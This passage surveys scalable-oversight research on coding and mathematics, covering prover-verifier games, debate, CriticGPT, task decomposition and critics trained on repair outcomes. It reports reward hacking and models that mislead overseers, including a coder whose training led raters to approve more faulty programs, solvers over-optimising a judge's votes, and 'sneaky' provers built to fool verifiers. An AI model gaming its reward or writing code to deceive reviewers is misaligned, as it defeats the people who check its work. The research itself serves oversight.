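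Training with the game improved accuracy about half as much as training only for correctness, and Kirchner and colleagues call the missing half a *legibility tax*. They also report that people got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds, but this comes from a pilot with only ten raters. The raters saw the rounds in order over a month, and the researchers warn that practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

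The method produces better answers than the original model does, and they are just as easy to check, but it achieves half the improvement of training for correctness alone. Later verifiers were also better at picking a correct solution from an equal mix of right and wrong ones, which is a gain in both safety and capability.

Some of the legibility tax may arise because the prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a readable solution. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) takes up this idea. A solver first trains for correctness alone, then a "translator" learns to restate its solutions in a form that a weaker verifier model can check. A faithful translator is instructed to keep the solver's reasoning and answer, while a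 sneaky one is instructed to try to fool the verifier.

A translation is enough for checking whether an answer is right, but it is less useful for learning how the solver reached that answer, because the solver may not have used the clear and valid argument the translation gives. Kirchner and colleagues also distinguish a legible solution from an explanation of a model's reasoning.

The Chinese company DeepSeek faced a similar trade-off in a model it released. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, that reasoned well but was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, the developers added a reward for keeping to one language. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes the R1 report as saying that this reward caused "a slight degradation in the model's performance" but made the output more readable. DeepSeek accepted this small legibility tax because people prefer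 readable answers, so a tax does not always stop a developer from adopting a method.

### Debate on coding questions

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, with models as judges choosing between one right and one wrong answer to each question. Only one set, GSM8KQA, involved code. It is built from grade-school mathematics problems and tests both mathematics and coding. The main results pool it with four other sets on which the judge has the same information as the debaters, so they provide little evidence about code in particular.

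Across those five sets, debate beat a single adviser that had to defend the wrong answer half the time, but it did not clearly beat letting the judge answer alone. As judges, GPT-3.5 did a little better with debate than alone, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debate than alone. So did Gemini Pro 1.5, but it was judging debates between copies of itself.

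The results were more encouraging when the stronger model could choose its own side. If it chose the wrong answer, judges were much more likely to notice when an opponent argued back than when the model argued alone. But they also rejected the model's correct answers more often when it had an opponent. These experiments did not train the debaters or judges, so they could not show whether debate makes a model more accurate.

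*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) deals more directly with programs. A model wrote a solution to each of 976 competitive-programming problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether the program was correct. The researchers compared this judge with one that heard only the first model defend its own work. They scored each judge on how well it recognised correct and faulty programs, weighting the two equally.

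Debate raised this score by 14.0 percentage points, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt, for the strongest of three pairs of models, in which Qwen3.5-35B judged Qwen3.5-122B. It made no significant difference for the other two pairs. Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct programs from faulty ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims. For example, the judge could work through an input on which the critic said the program fails. In the pairs where debate failed, judges tended to summarise the critic's objection without checking it. The researchers treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs, including two on logic puzzles.

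Most of the benefit came from the critic's first comment, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In the successful pairs, the judge accepted fewer wrong answers while rejecting about as many correct ones as before. The researchers showed that checking improved, but they did not train a coding model on these verdicts to test whether its coding would improve too.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on mathematics. They trained one Gemini model both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker Gemini model, whose weights stayed fixed, acted as judge and voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

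Without a critic, the solver over-optimised its reward, which kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver maintained its accuracy. Peak accuracy was also slightly higher, at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

Unlike the process supervision experiment, this one measured the overseer's reliability as well as the solver's accuracy, and both improved. The researchers care more about steady accuracy than the two-point gain, since a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. The result depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic won almost every time because the judge mistook long critiques for strong ones.

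The other experiments they review on training debaters used mathematics or reading comprehension, but they include tasks involving records of long coding sessions among those where they expect methods like debate to be needed most.

### What became of these methods

Process supervision soon proved less reliable outside the conditions of the 2023 experiment. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) summarises work from 2024 which found that existing step-scoring models usually failed on problems harder than those in MATH and a set of grade-school problems, and that they did worse than general models prompted to criticise each step.

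DeepSeek tried rewarding individual steps while developing R1 but gave up. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, the developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They wrote that using a model to score steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and requires repeatedly retraining the scorer. They also avoided neural reward models in R1-Zero's large-scale reinforcement learning because they feared reward hacking.

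DeepSeek's complaint is about training, so it does not contradict Lightman and colleagues, who used their checker only to choose among solutions from a fixed model. Some of the difficulty would carry over to code. A coding agent's commands and edits divide its work into obvious steps, but it may not be clear whether an early edit was right until the whole program runs.

Researchers in mathematics have kept using step labels while looking for cheaper ways to get them. One method, Math-Shepherd, has a model finish the solution many times from a given step and rates the step by how often the finished solutions are right. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and uses them to train a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary prose. The paper describes the step labels from Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI as part of the research it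 builds on.

The link is less certain for *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a model that writes and checks mathematical proofs. Its developers trained a verifier to find faults in proofs, and added a further check to reduce how often it reported faults that didn't exist. They then rewarded the proof-writing model for finding and fixing problems in its own work before submitting it. As its proofs became harder to verify, they used more computation to check them and trained a better verifier on the results. Ten months after R1, DeepSeek was therefore training on a model's judgement of reasoning, despite its earlier complaint about the burden of retraining.

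Like the prover-verifier game, this approach alternates between a model that writes and a model that checks. But the developers don't list a sneaky prover among their main contributions, and their stated goal is to solve research-level mathematics, not to make a model easier to supervise. The resemblance alone does not show that the idea came from safety research, because anyone who wants better proofs and has no answer key has a reason to build a good verifier.

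The same caution applies to OpenAI's own models. OpenAI published the prover-verifier research of Kirchner and colleagues, but the idea that a commercial system grew out of it is an inference. Press reports have described a "universal verifier" at the company. The verifier in the paper handled one set of grade-school problems and needed an answer key for training, so building one that worked in every field would have required solving problems that the paper left open.

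## Helping people judge programs: misleading code, CriticGPT and task decomposition

The mathematics experiments used an answer key to determine which solutions were right. A developer who trains a coding model on human ratings usually has no such key and depends on what the raters notice. Three studies from 2024 measured how well people judge or repair programs written by models. In one, researchers trained a coding model to pass the kind of quick check that people make, and raters then approved more of its faulty programs. In another, OpenAI gave reviewers CriticGPT, a critic model that comments on the code. In the third, a model split faulty programs into smaller pieces so that people could repair them.

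### Code that passes a quick check

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether ordinary training on human feedback can teach a model to make wrong answers look right. For one of their two tasks, programming, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter coding model on reference solutions to competition problems from APPS, then trained it with reinforcement learning.

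The researchers did not have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they built a substitute. In a pilot study, people checking programs mostly wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The researchers therefore rewarded the coder when its program passed the problem's two easiest tests, meaning those that most of the starting coder's programs passed. An APPS problem has 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them. The two-test reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.49 for the full set of tests. Two people's verdicts correlated at 0.63, so the two-test reward predicted a rater's verdict nearly as well as another rater did.

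Ten human raters then judged the programs. They were university students with Python experience, mainly studying computer science and electronic engineering. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. They did not know whether a program came from the coder before or after reinforcement learning. They rated their confidence that each program was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval. The pay encouraged them to commit to a verdict, with nine dollars for a confident correct answer, two for "unsure", and one for a confident mistake.

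After training, the raters approved programs more often, by 14.3 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely changed.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Faulty programs that raters approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The second row covers only problems that the coder got wrong both before and after training, so it compares faulty programs for the same problems. The raters caught about 70% of the faulty programs written before training and about 52% of those written afterwards. They put no less effort into checking the trained coder's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. Nine of the ten raters made more mistakes than before, though with so few raters the increase only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

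The raters' explanations and tests suggest why they missed the faults. Faulty programs from the starting coder typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while some from the trained coder passed all three to five of the rater's tests. One of these passed only 26.8% of the problem's own tests. The starting coder's answer to the same problem passed 58.3%, but raters could easily find its error because the code was clearly divided into functions. The trained coder's faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which led raters to rely on tests instead of reading the code. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that reviewers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

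The coder had never seen the raters' tests, but it had learned to pass two easy tests per problem, and this carried over to the easy tests the raters wrote.

Wen and colleagues also trained a version of the coder that earned a reward only when its program passed every test. Its programs were correct more often, and raters' approval of faulty ones rose much less than under the two-test reward. With the two-test reward, the same training method had raised ratings without improving the coder's ability. A developer in that position will get better programs by strengthening the oversight, because the coder can no longer earn its reward by passing an easy check.

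The researchers then looked for an automatic way to spot the misleading programs. In earlier work, a detector that uses a model's internal activity had scored 99.3% at identifying flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, compared with 50% for guessing. A similar detector did little better than guessing on the programs from this experiment.

### A challenge to the evidence

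Chandna, Fluri and Carroll soon published a detailed criticism of the study, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They accept that training on human approval can reward a model for misleading people, but dispute that this experiment shows it happening under normal training, because they found serious problems in the experiment's code.

The worst problems affected the study's other task, answering questions about long stories. The code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding convincing but could not check whether it was true. Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of this experiment with the full stories and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training,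 and the reward hacking disappeared. When they put the cuts back but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing but the reward hacking did not return, so the missing text alone does not explain the original result.

The programming task had a milder form of the same problem. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Chandna and colleagues suggest this limit may have encouraged the coder to write dense programs, which are harder to read. They did not repeat the programming training or the human-rater study, so they have not shown that the programming result is wrong.

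Wen and colleagues told their critics that the cuts and the missing information were part of the design, since real raters also work with limited information. The critics reply that the paper never mentions either.

The programming result has better support than the one on stories. Its reward came from running real tests, so it depended at least partly on whether the program worked. Correctness also improved when the reward required passing every test, which suggests that the cuts did not stop the coder from learning, if that version had the same limits. It is unclear how large the effect would be without the cuts, and how much of the tangled code came from the length limit. The coder also trained only on a rule that imitates people's ratings of programs, not on actual ratings.

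### How CriticGPT learned to find bugs

If raters miss faults, a developer can give them a critic. CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues built at OpenAI, is a model from the GPT-4 family that reads a request and the answer to it, quotes passages from the answer, and comments on each. Given the function that was supposed to open files only inside "/safedir", it pointed out the flaw in the path check but also exaggerated the seriousness of other problems in the same program.

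The contractors who planted bugs for its training edited code that ChatGPT had written. The paper's example is a function that makes a list of *n* empty lists:

```python
# Before
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]

# After a contractor's edit
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

The second version repeats a single list *n* times, so adding an item to one of the lists adds it to all of them, even though both versions appear to return the same thing. After planting a bug, the contractor described it as if they had found it in a code review.

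The contractor then ran a critic on the altered program three times. If the critic found the bug every time, the contractor was supposed to plant a subtler one, though this rule was not strictly enforced. The researchers replaced the critic with a newer version twice during data collection. Much of the training data therefore consisted of bugs that an early CriticGPT had sometimes missed.

Next, the same contractor compared four critiques of the program. Three came from models, and the fourth came from the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it identified the planted bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, and whether it contained trivial complaints or invented bugs. They also gave each critique an overall rating.

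The contractors often disagreed about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for, and knowing about one in advance made them more consistent. Critics trained only on unaltered programs performed much worse in automated evaluations, including on bugs that ChatGPT had produced naturally.

The rest of the training was ordinary RLHF, with a reward model that learned to predict the contractors' overall rankings. Other researchers have since trained critics without human raters by rewarding comments that lead to a working program.

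### Bugs found and bugs invented

A critic that makes more complaints is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to invent one. Throughout their project, McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones.

They used a search procedure to control the balance after training.

1. The program running the search makes the critic start by quoting a passage from the answer, and the critic writes four possible critiques.
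2. The reward model scores the four, and the search keeps the best two.
3. The search makes the critic add another quotation to each of these, and the critic writes four continuations of each. The search again keeps the best two.
4. After four rounds there are 28 critiques. The search chooses the one with the highest value of *r* + *λh*, where *r* is the reward model's score, *h* is the number of quoted passages, and *λ* is a number that the researchers set.

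In an invented example, a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. If *λ* is 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the search picks the short critique. If *λ* is 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so it picks the long one. A developer can therefore get more thorough or more cautious critiques by changing *λ*, without retraining the critic. The researchers tried four settings, which averaged between two and five comments, and used the setting that averaged four for most of their results.

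Without the search, CriticGPT's claims were more often right than ChatGPT's, but its critiques could be less thorough on natural bugs. It had learned to leave out several kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. The search made its critiques more thorough on both kinds of bug.

The researchers did not know which setting would be best for training a coder. They considered it too expensive to find out, because each setting would have needed its own set of ratings and its own coder. The choice matters because a convincing but false comment can lead a rater to mark down a correct program, and the coder then trains on that mistake.

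### What CriticGPT improved

The contractors evaluated critiques without knowing who had written them. On programs with planted bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT and ChatGPT, which was simply prompted to write a critique, both caught many more of the bugs than contractors did. The researchers roughly estimated that a larger ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match CriticGPT, even when CriticGPT didn't use the search. But CriticGPT had mostly trained on planted bugs.

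The researchers also tested CriticGPT on natural bugs, which came from ChatGPT answers that a rater had marked down. CriticGPT's advantage over people was smaller on these bugs.

| Comparison on natural bugs | How often contractors preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT over people | 62.8% |
| People with CriticGPT over people alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% |

Even this test may leave out the bugs that matter most for oversight. A person had already found each bug in the set, so it contained none that all the raters had overlooked.

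In the human-critic teams, a contractor edited CriticGPT's comments. Contractors often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added their own. The teams wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone. They were no more thorough than CriticGPT by itself, but they made fewer trivial complaints and invented fewer bugs, so the person helped mainly by removing bad comments. On natural bugs, the teams combined thoroughness and accuracy better than CriticGPT did at any search setting.

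OpenAI's announcement of these results, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), says that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This figure matches how often the teams' critiques were preferred. It does not mean that people with a critic judged more programs correctly.

McAleese and colleagues tested directly whether critiques help people pick out correct code, and found no significant benefit. They gave contractors two solutions to a difficult competition problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. The critiques came from an early critic, without the search. The researchers suspect the comparison was uneven, because they had run the coder many times to find a solution that worked but gave the critic only one attempt at each critique.

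Another experiment, mostly on tasks other than code, found more benefit. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer using the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second rater marked "flawless" answers that low only 6% of the time. The two figures are not fully comparable, since the 24% applies only to answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

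Critics' written comments also identified bugs that simple classifiers missed. The researchers trained separate models only to classify whether someone had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still found the planted bug about 54% of the time.

These results don't show that CriticGPT made a coder better, because McAleese and colleagues did not retrain a coder on the improved ratings. They write that the ideal test would compare coders trained with and without the critic's help, but that this was too expensive. Instead, they assume that if raters catch more bugs, the resulting data will produce a better coder. They note that this might fail because a critic can remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and a coder could learn from those.

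The gain in coding is therefore only a reasonable inference. The misleading-code experiment partly supports it, since a better check there produced a better coder. But the researchers in that experiment replaced two easy tests with the complete set, which improved oversight much more than a critic's comments would.

The OpenAI researchers say they aim to help people judge a model's answers, unlike research on self-correction, which tries to improve the answers themselves. But they also say that getting current models to write programs with fewer bugs would have practical value. They warn that strong bug-finding tools could help attackers, though they did not think CriticGPT was good enough to make much difference. OpenAI said in June 2024 that it was starting to bring similar models into its rating process, and it has since deployed an AI reviewer for its engineers' code.

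### Splitting a program into pieces

Another way to help people judge a program, besides giving them a critic's feedback, is to make the program easier to understand so that they can find its faults themselves. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rewrite faulty programs as sets of smaller functions, each with a description of what it was supposed to do.

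There are many ways to divide up a program, and some help more than others. The researchers measured how useful a division was by watching people repair the result. They gave each divided program a score they call its *assistive value*:

η = ∫₀ᵀ eval(*t*) d*t*

Here eval(*t*) is the share of tests that the program passes after a person has worked on it for time *t*, and *T* is the length of the session. The score is the area under the curve of eval(*t*) over the session, so it is higher when people repair more of the program and when they do so sooner. Suppose a program initially passes 40% of its tests and the session lasts 30 minutes. If a person fixes it completely after 20 minutes, the score is 0.4 × 20 + 1 × 10, or 18. If a better division lets them fix it after 5 minutes, the score is 0.4 × 5 + 1 × 25, or 27.

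After each repair, the programmer explained how the division had helped or hindered them. The researchers selected five pairs of divisions where one scored much higher than the other and the programmers' comments explained why. They included these pairs as examples in GPT-4's prompts.

To divide a new program, GPT-4 first makes an ordinary attempt and predicts what a person would criticise about it. It then writes improved versions and chooses the one it expects to help people most. GPT-4's weights do not change. The researchers rejected any divided program whose outputs differed from the original's on the test cases. This kept GPT-4 from fixing the bug itself, so any improvement in the final program had to come from the person.

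The human study used 30 competition problems that GPT-4 had failed to solve. The researchers recruited 30 programmers and recorded 177 hours of work. Eleven were experts, including six medallists from national or international informatics olympiads. The other 19 could solve medium LeetCode problems but rarely hard ones.

| Programs fully repaired | Original program | Divided program |
|---|---|---|
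| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |

On 30 problems, these percentages correspond to 9 repairs by non-experts without help and 19 with it, and 17 and 27 by experts. Non-experts with help did slightly better than experts without it. Help also made non-experts faster: they took 12 minutes to reach an average of 68% of tests passed with the divided programs, and 40 with the originals. Most of the benefit came on hard problems, and results on easy ones improved very little.

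Participants' comments show why some divisions worked well. In one program, GPT-4 had put two special cases into their own functions, `check_zero_piles` and `check_same_piles`. With these set apart, people quickly noticed that the program was missing a third special case it needed.

The researchers also tried a fixed rule that moved every loop and if-statement into its own function. The rule produced the simplest pieces by a standard measure of complexity, but it helped people less than the learned method did.

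People were also poor judges of what would help them. When programmers guessed which of two ways of dividing a program would make it easier to repair, they were right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 was right 66.7% of the time without examples and 78.1% with examples from earlier repairs. Training an assistant on reviewers' stated preferences may therefore reward help that doesn't improve their work. This could affect CriticGPT, whose reward model learned from contractors' ratings of critiques, although those contractors knew the planted bug and could check critiques against it.

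Participants could submit their programs during the session, and the task ended early if a program passed all the hidden tests. Overseers often lack this kind of feedback. The experiment therefore shows that people got better at repairing a program when they could find out from tests whether they had succeeded, but not that they could recognise a correct program without that information. The researchers also did not test the method on the kind of misleading bugs that people tend to overlook.

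### Who improved

In the misleading-code experiment, the researchers changed the coder. In the two studies of assistance, the coder stayed the same and people got help.

| Study | What changed | Effect on people | Effect on the coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading code | The coder's training | They approved more faulty programs | Higher ratings, but little change in correctness |
| CriticGPT | Reviewers got a critic | They wrote more thorough critiques | Not retrained |
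| Task decomposition | Repairers got divided programs | They repaired more programs, and did so faster | Not retrained |

The people who improved did so while using the tool, and neither study of assistance tested whether contractors became better reviewers, or programmers better debuggers, after they stopped using it. In CriticGPT's case, the improvement is most accurately attributed to the team of person and critic, because the critic supplied most of the comments and the person filtered them.

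Task decomposition can also help a model without any person involved. In the same study, Wen and colleagues had GPT-4 repair its own programs. On CodeContests, it solved 6.3% of the problems when it worked from the original programs and 12.5% from the divided ones. On APPS, the figures were 18.3% and 21.7%. These gains came from the same divisions that helped people, without any further training of GPT-4.

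GPT-4 also became better at judging its own programs, but it was still poor at it. On APPS, its verdicts were right 10.2% of the time for original programs and 42.9% for divided ones, whereas random verdicts would be right about half the time. The 10.2% figure suggests that GPT-4 was calling nearly all of its original programs correct when most were faulty, so some of the improvement may come simply from rejecting programs more often.

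GPT-4 solved slightly fewer APPS problems when the researchers asked it to write programs in the more readable, divided form from the start (16.7%) than when it wrote in its usual way (18.3%). The difference is only about two problems out of 120, but it resembles the legibility tax that Kirchner and colleagues found in mathematics. Writing the program first and dividing it afterwards avoids this loss of accuracy.

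Both methods can improve a person's work, but the coder's ability stays the same unless a developer trains it on what the person produced. Wen and colleagues treat each repaired program as a label that could serve as training data, and McAleese and colleagues hoped that better ratings would lead to a better coder. Neither group carried out that training.

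## Critics rewarded when the code gets fixed

CriticGPT learned from people's ratings of its comments, but researchers can also judge a comment by whether it helps fix the code. They show the comment to the coding model, let the model revise the program, and run the tests. This method needs no human raters and trains the critic directly to improve code. It is easy to measure the gain in coding but harder to tell whether the critic has become better at finding faults, because a comment that gives away the answer also gets the program fixed.

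### Learning from written feedback

In an early version of the idea, the critics were people. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) used CodeGen-Mono, a 6.1-billion-parameter coding model, and MBPP, a set of 974 short Python tasks for beginners.

1. The coder wrote 30 programs for each task, and the researchers picked out tasks where all 30 failed.
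2. For each of these tasks, a paid annotator chose one faulty program and described what was wrong and how to fix it.
3. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned to follow such feedback, revised the program.
4. The researchers kept revisions that passed the tests and fine-tuned the original coder on them.

Fine-tuning the coder on only 78 revised programs raised its pass rate on 100 held-out tasks from 26% to 36%. Fine-tuning on the benchmark's own solutions to the same tasks gave 22%, and fine-tuning on the annotators' own corrections gave 33%. The researchers suspect that the revised programs worked better than the benchmark's because they were closer to what the coder already tended to write. When a GPT-3.5 model wrote both the feedback and the revisions, the coder reached 25% at best.

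The researchers also checked that the model was using the feedback. Before any fine-tuning, it repaired 13.8% of the faulty programs within ten attempts when given the right feedback, and 4.0% when given feedback meant for a different program.

Chen and colleagues call their method "a weak version of scalable oversight", because people improve the coder by evaluating its work instead of writing solutions. But the annotators had to explain how to fix the code as well as what was wrong with it. In one task, the coder was supposed to add up the three smallest positive numbers in a list, but it added up the three smallest numbers of any sign. The annotator pointed this out and told the coder to ignore zero and negative numbers. Someone who can write that feedback already knows how to solve the task, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the task is too hard for the supervisor.

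### A critic that learns from repairs

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced the annotators with a model in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, CTRL, starts with two copies of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. One copy stays frozen and writes the code, while the other is trained as the critic.

The researchers first trained the critic on example critiques from a model that was given the test results, such as an input on which the program failed and the correct output. They fine-tuned the critic to write the same critiques from the problem and program alone.

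Reinforcement learning followed, on 18,820 competition problems.

1. The frozen coder writes a program.
2. The critic writes eight critiques of it, each with an analysis, suggested improvements and a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect".
3. The coder revises the program eight times, once for each critique.
4. A test runner executes the revisions. A critique earns 1 if its revision passes every test and 0 otherwise.
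5. The training algorithm makes the critiques that beat the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on the critique's *advantage*, (*R* − *μ*)/*σ*, where *R* is its reward and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If two of the eight revisions pass, the two successful critiques get +1.73 each and the other six get −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the critic learns only from programs where some revisions pass and others fail.

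After training, the critic works without running any tests. On CodeContests, the same frozen coder solved the following shares of problems after one revision:

| Feedback given to the coder | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.88% |
| Raw test results | 8.97% |
| Untrained critic | 8.36% |
| Untrained critic that saw the test results | 11.76% |
| GPT-4o as critic | 10.67% |
| Critic trained on examples only | 8.36% |
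| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.76% |

The fully trained critic did as well without test results as the untrained critic did with them. Nearly two-thirds of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from revisions breaking fewer correct programs. Revisions broke a correct program on 3.03% of problems when the critic was trained only on examples, and on 0.85% after reinforcement learning. The share of problems on which revisions repaired a faulty program rose less, from 3.52% to 4.73%.

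The critic's verdicts hardly improved during this stage. On macro F1, a standard measure of how well the verdicts separated correct programs from faulty ones (higher is better), the untrained critic scored 61.19, the critic trained on examples scored 68.55, and the final critic scored 69.10. Almost all the improvement in judging therefore came from the examples, which were written with known test results. The reward for repair mainly improved the revised code.

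### More rounds, and a stronger coder

The critic and coder can repeat the exchange until the critic calls the program correct. Xie and colleagues describe this with two probabilities. Let *c* be the chance that a correct program stays correct after a revision, and *w* the chance that a wrong one becomes correct. If a share *p* of programs is correct before a round, the share afterwards is

*p*′ = *pc* + (1 − *p*)*w*

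In the first round on CodeContests, the trained critic's results correspond to a *c* of about 0.89 and a *w* of about 0.05. If those rates held, five rounds would bring the pass rate to about 22%. The measured pass rate was 14.18% after two rounds, 15.15% after three and 16.24% after five. Some slowing is to be expected, since the easy repairs come first and the exchange stops whenever the critic wrongly approves a program. Five rounds with the trained critic still doubled the pass rate, while five with the untrained critic brought it to only 9.21%.

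The gains were much smaller on two other benchmarks. Five rounds with the trained critic raised the coder's pass rate from 30.54% to 33.39% on LiveCodeBench, and from 77.83% to 78.68% on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests.

The researchers then paired the critic with GPT-4o, a coder it had never trained with. They present the results as evidence for scalable oversight, because a weaker model helped a stronger one.

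| GPT-4o's pass rate | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 20.61% | 32.32% | 77.67% |
| Untrained Qwen critic, five rounds | 19.52% | 35.54% | 76.08% |
| GPT-4o as its own critic, five rounds | 20.61% | 35.18% | 76.61% |
| Trained Qwen critic, five rounds | 25.45% | 34.11% | 77.94% |

CodeContests is the only good test of this claim, because GPT-4o solved over two and a half times as many of its problems as Qwen2.5-Coder did. On the other two benchmarks, the models started within two points of each other. The trained critic improved results on CodeContests by nearly five points, but on LiveCodeBench it helped less than the untrained critic.

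### Reporting a fault or supplying the fix

CTRL gives a critic the same reward for reporting "this fails on an empty list" as for supplying the missing line. The difference matters to a supervisor because people can check a reported fault against the program and use it to decide whether to trust the code. A critic that supplies solutions has to be able to solve the problem itself, and a supervisor of a much stronger coder can't count on that ability.

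Xie and colleagues instructed their critic not to give direct solutions, but they did not measure how often its comments did so. In the samples they printed, the comments give away part of the solution. One problem is to decide whether a list of "equal" and "not equal" signs between neighbouring numbers in a circle can be consistent. The critic correctly located the error where the end of the circle meets the beginning. It then outlined a new program by recommending union-find, a data structure for tracking which items belong together, and explaining how to apply it.

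In another sample, the coder had to count the substrings that met either of two conditions, but it handled substrings that met both incorrectly. The critic identified this error but recommended looping over every substring, which is simple but slow. Across LiveCodeBench, the share of programs that timed out rose from 10.54% without a critic to 16.61% with the trained critic. The critic may have caused this increase by often recommending simple but slow methods, though the researchers did not test that explanation.

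The trained critic also led to more rewriting. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between revised and original programs was 0.313 with the trained critic and 0.482 when the coder criticised itself. This difference alone is not conclusive, because a program built on the wrong algorithm has to be rewritten anyway.

One remedy is to reward the critic for correctly judging whether an answer is right, as well as for the revision that follows. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that critics rewarded only for the revised answer were poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and that some became so cautious that they encouraged the other model to keep its answers unchanged. *RefCritic* (2025), which covers mathematics, rewards a critic for both a correct judgment and a successful revision. The resulting critic could also identify the step where a solution went wrong,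 which is better evidence that it can find errors than a higher pass rate is. It did this without training on labels for individual steps.

### Critics that may not write the code

In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a critic's help consists of supplied solutions. Frozen coding agents worked on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and a critic read the record of their work every five or ten steps. The critic was Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model than the agents. One prompt let it suggest exact commands and code, while the other limited it to general guidance, such as telling an agent that it was repeating a failed test.

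| Tasks solved | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 8.8% | 20.0% |
| Critic limited to general guidance | 26.8% | 38.2% |
| Critic free to suggest commands and code | 40.6% | 48.0% |

The researchers then took a sample of 50 tasks and counted how many lines in the agent's final patch came word for word from the critic. When the critic could suggest code every five steps, copied lines made up more than 30% of the patch in 23 of the 50 tasks. Under the restricted prompt, that happened in only one. The researchers call the copying "backseat driving".

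The restriction reduced the first agent's gain by 43% and the second's by 35%. Copying may not explain all of that loss, since the restricted comments were also much shorter. More than half of each gain remained, so a strong critic can help a great deal without writing the patch. But counting copied lines would miss a comment that describes the solution in words.

Gandhi and colleagues used the restricted form to train small critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Unlike CTRL's training, theirs did not reward the critic when the agent went on to solve the task, because that depends more on the agent than on the critic. The small models first learned to imitate Opus's comments. The 4B critic then wrote ten comments at each point, a judge model picked the best and worst for correctness and clarity, and training made comments like the best one more likely.

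| Frozen agent | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Trained 4B critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 14.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash (30B) | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 28.2% |

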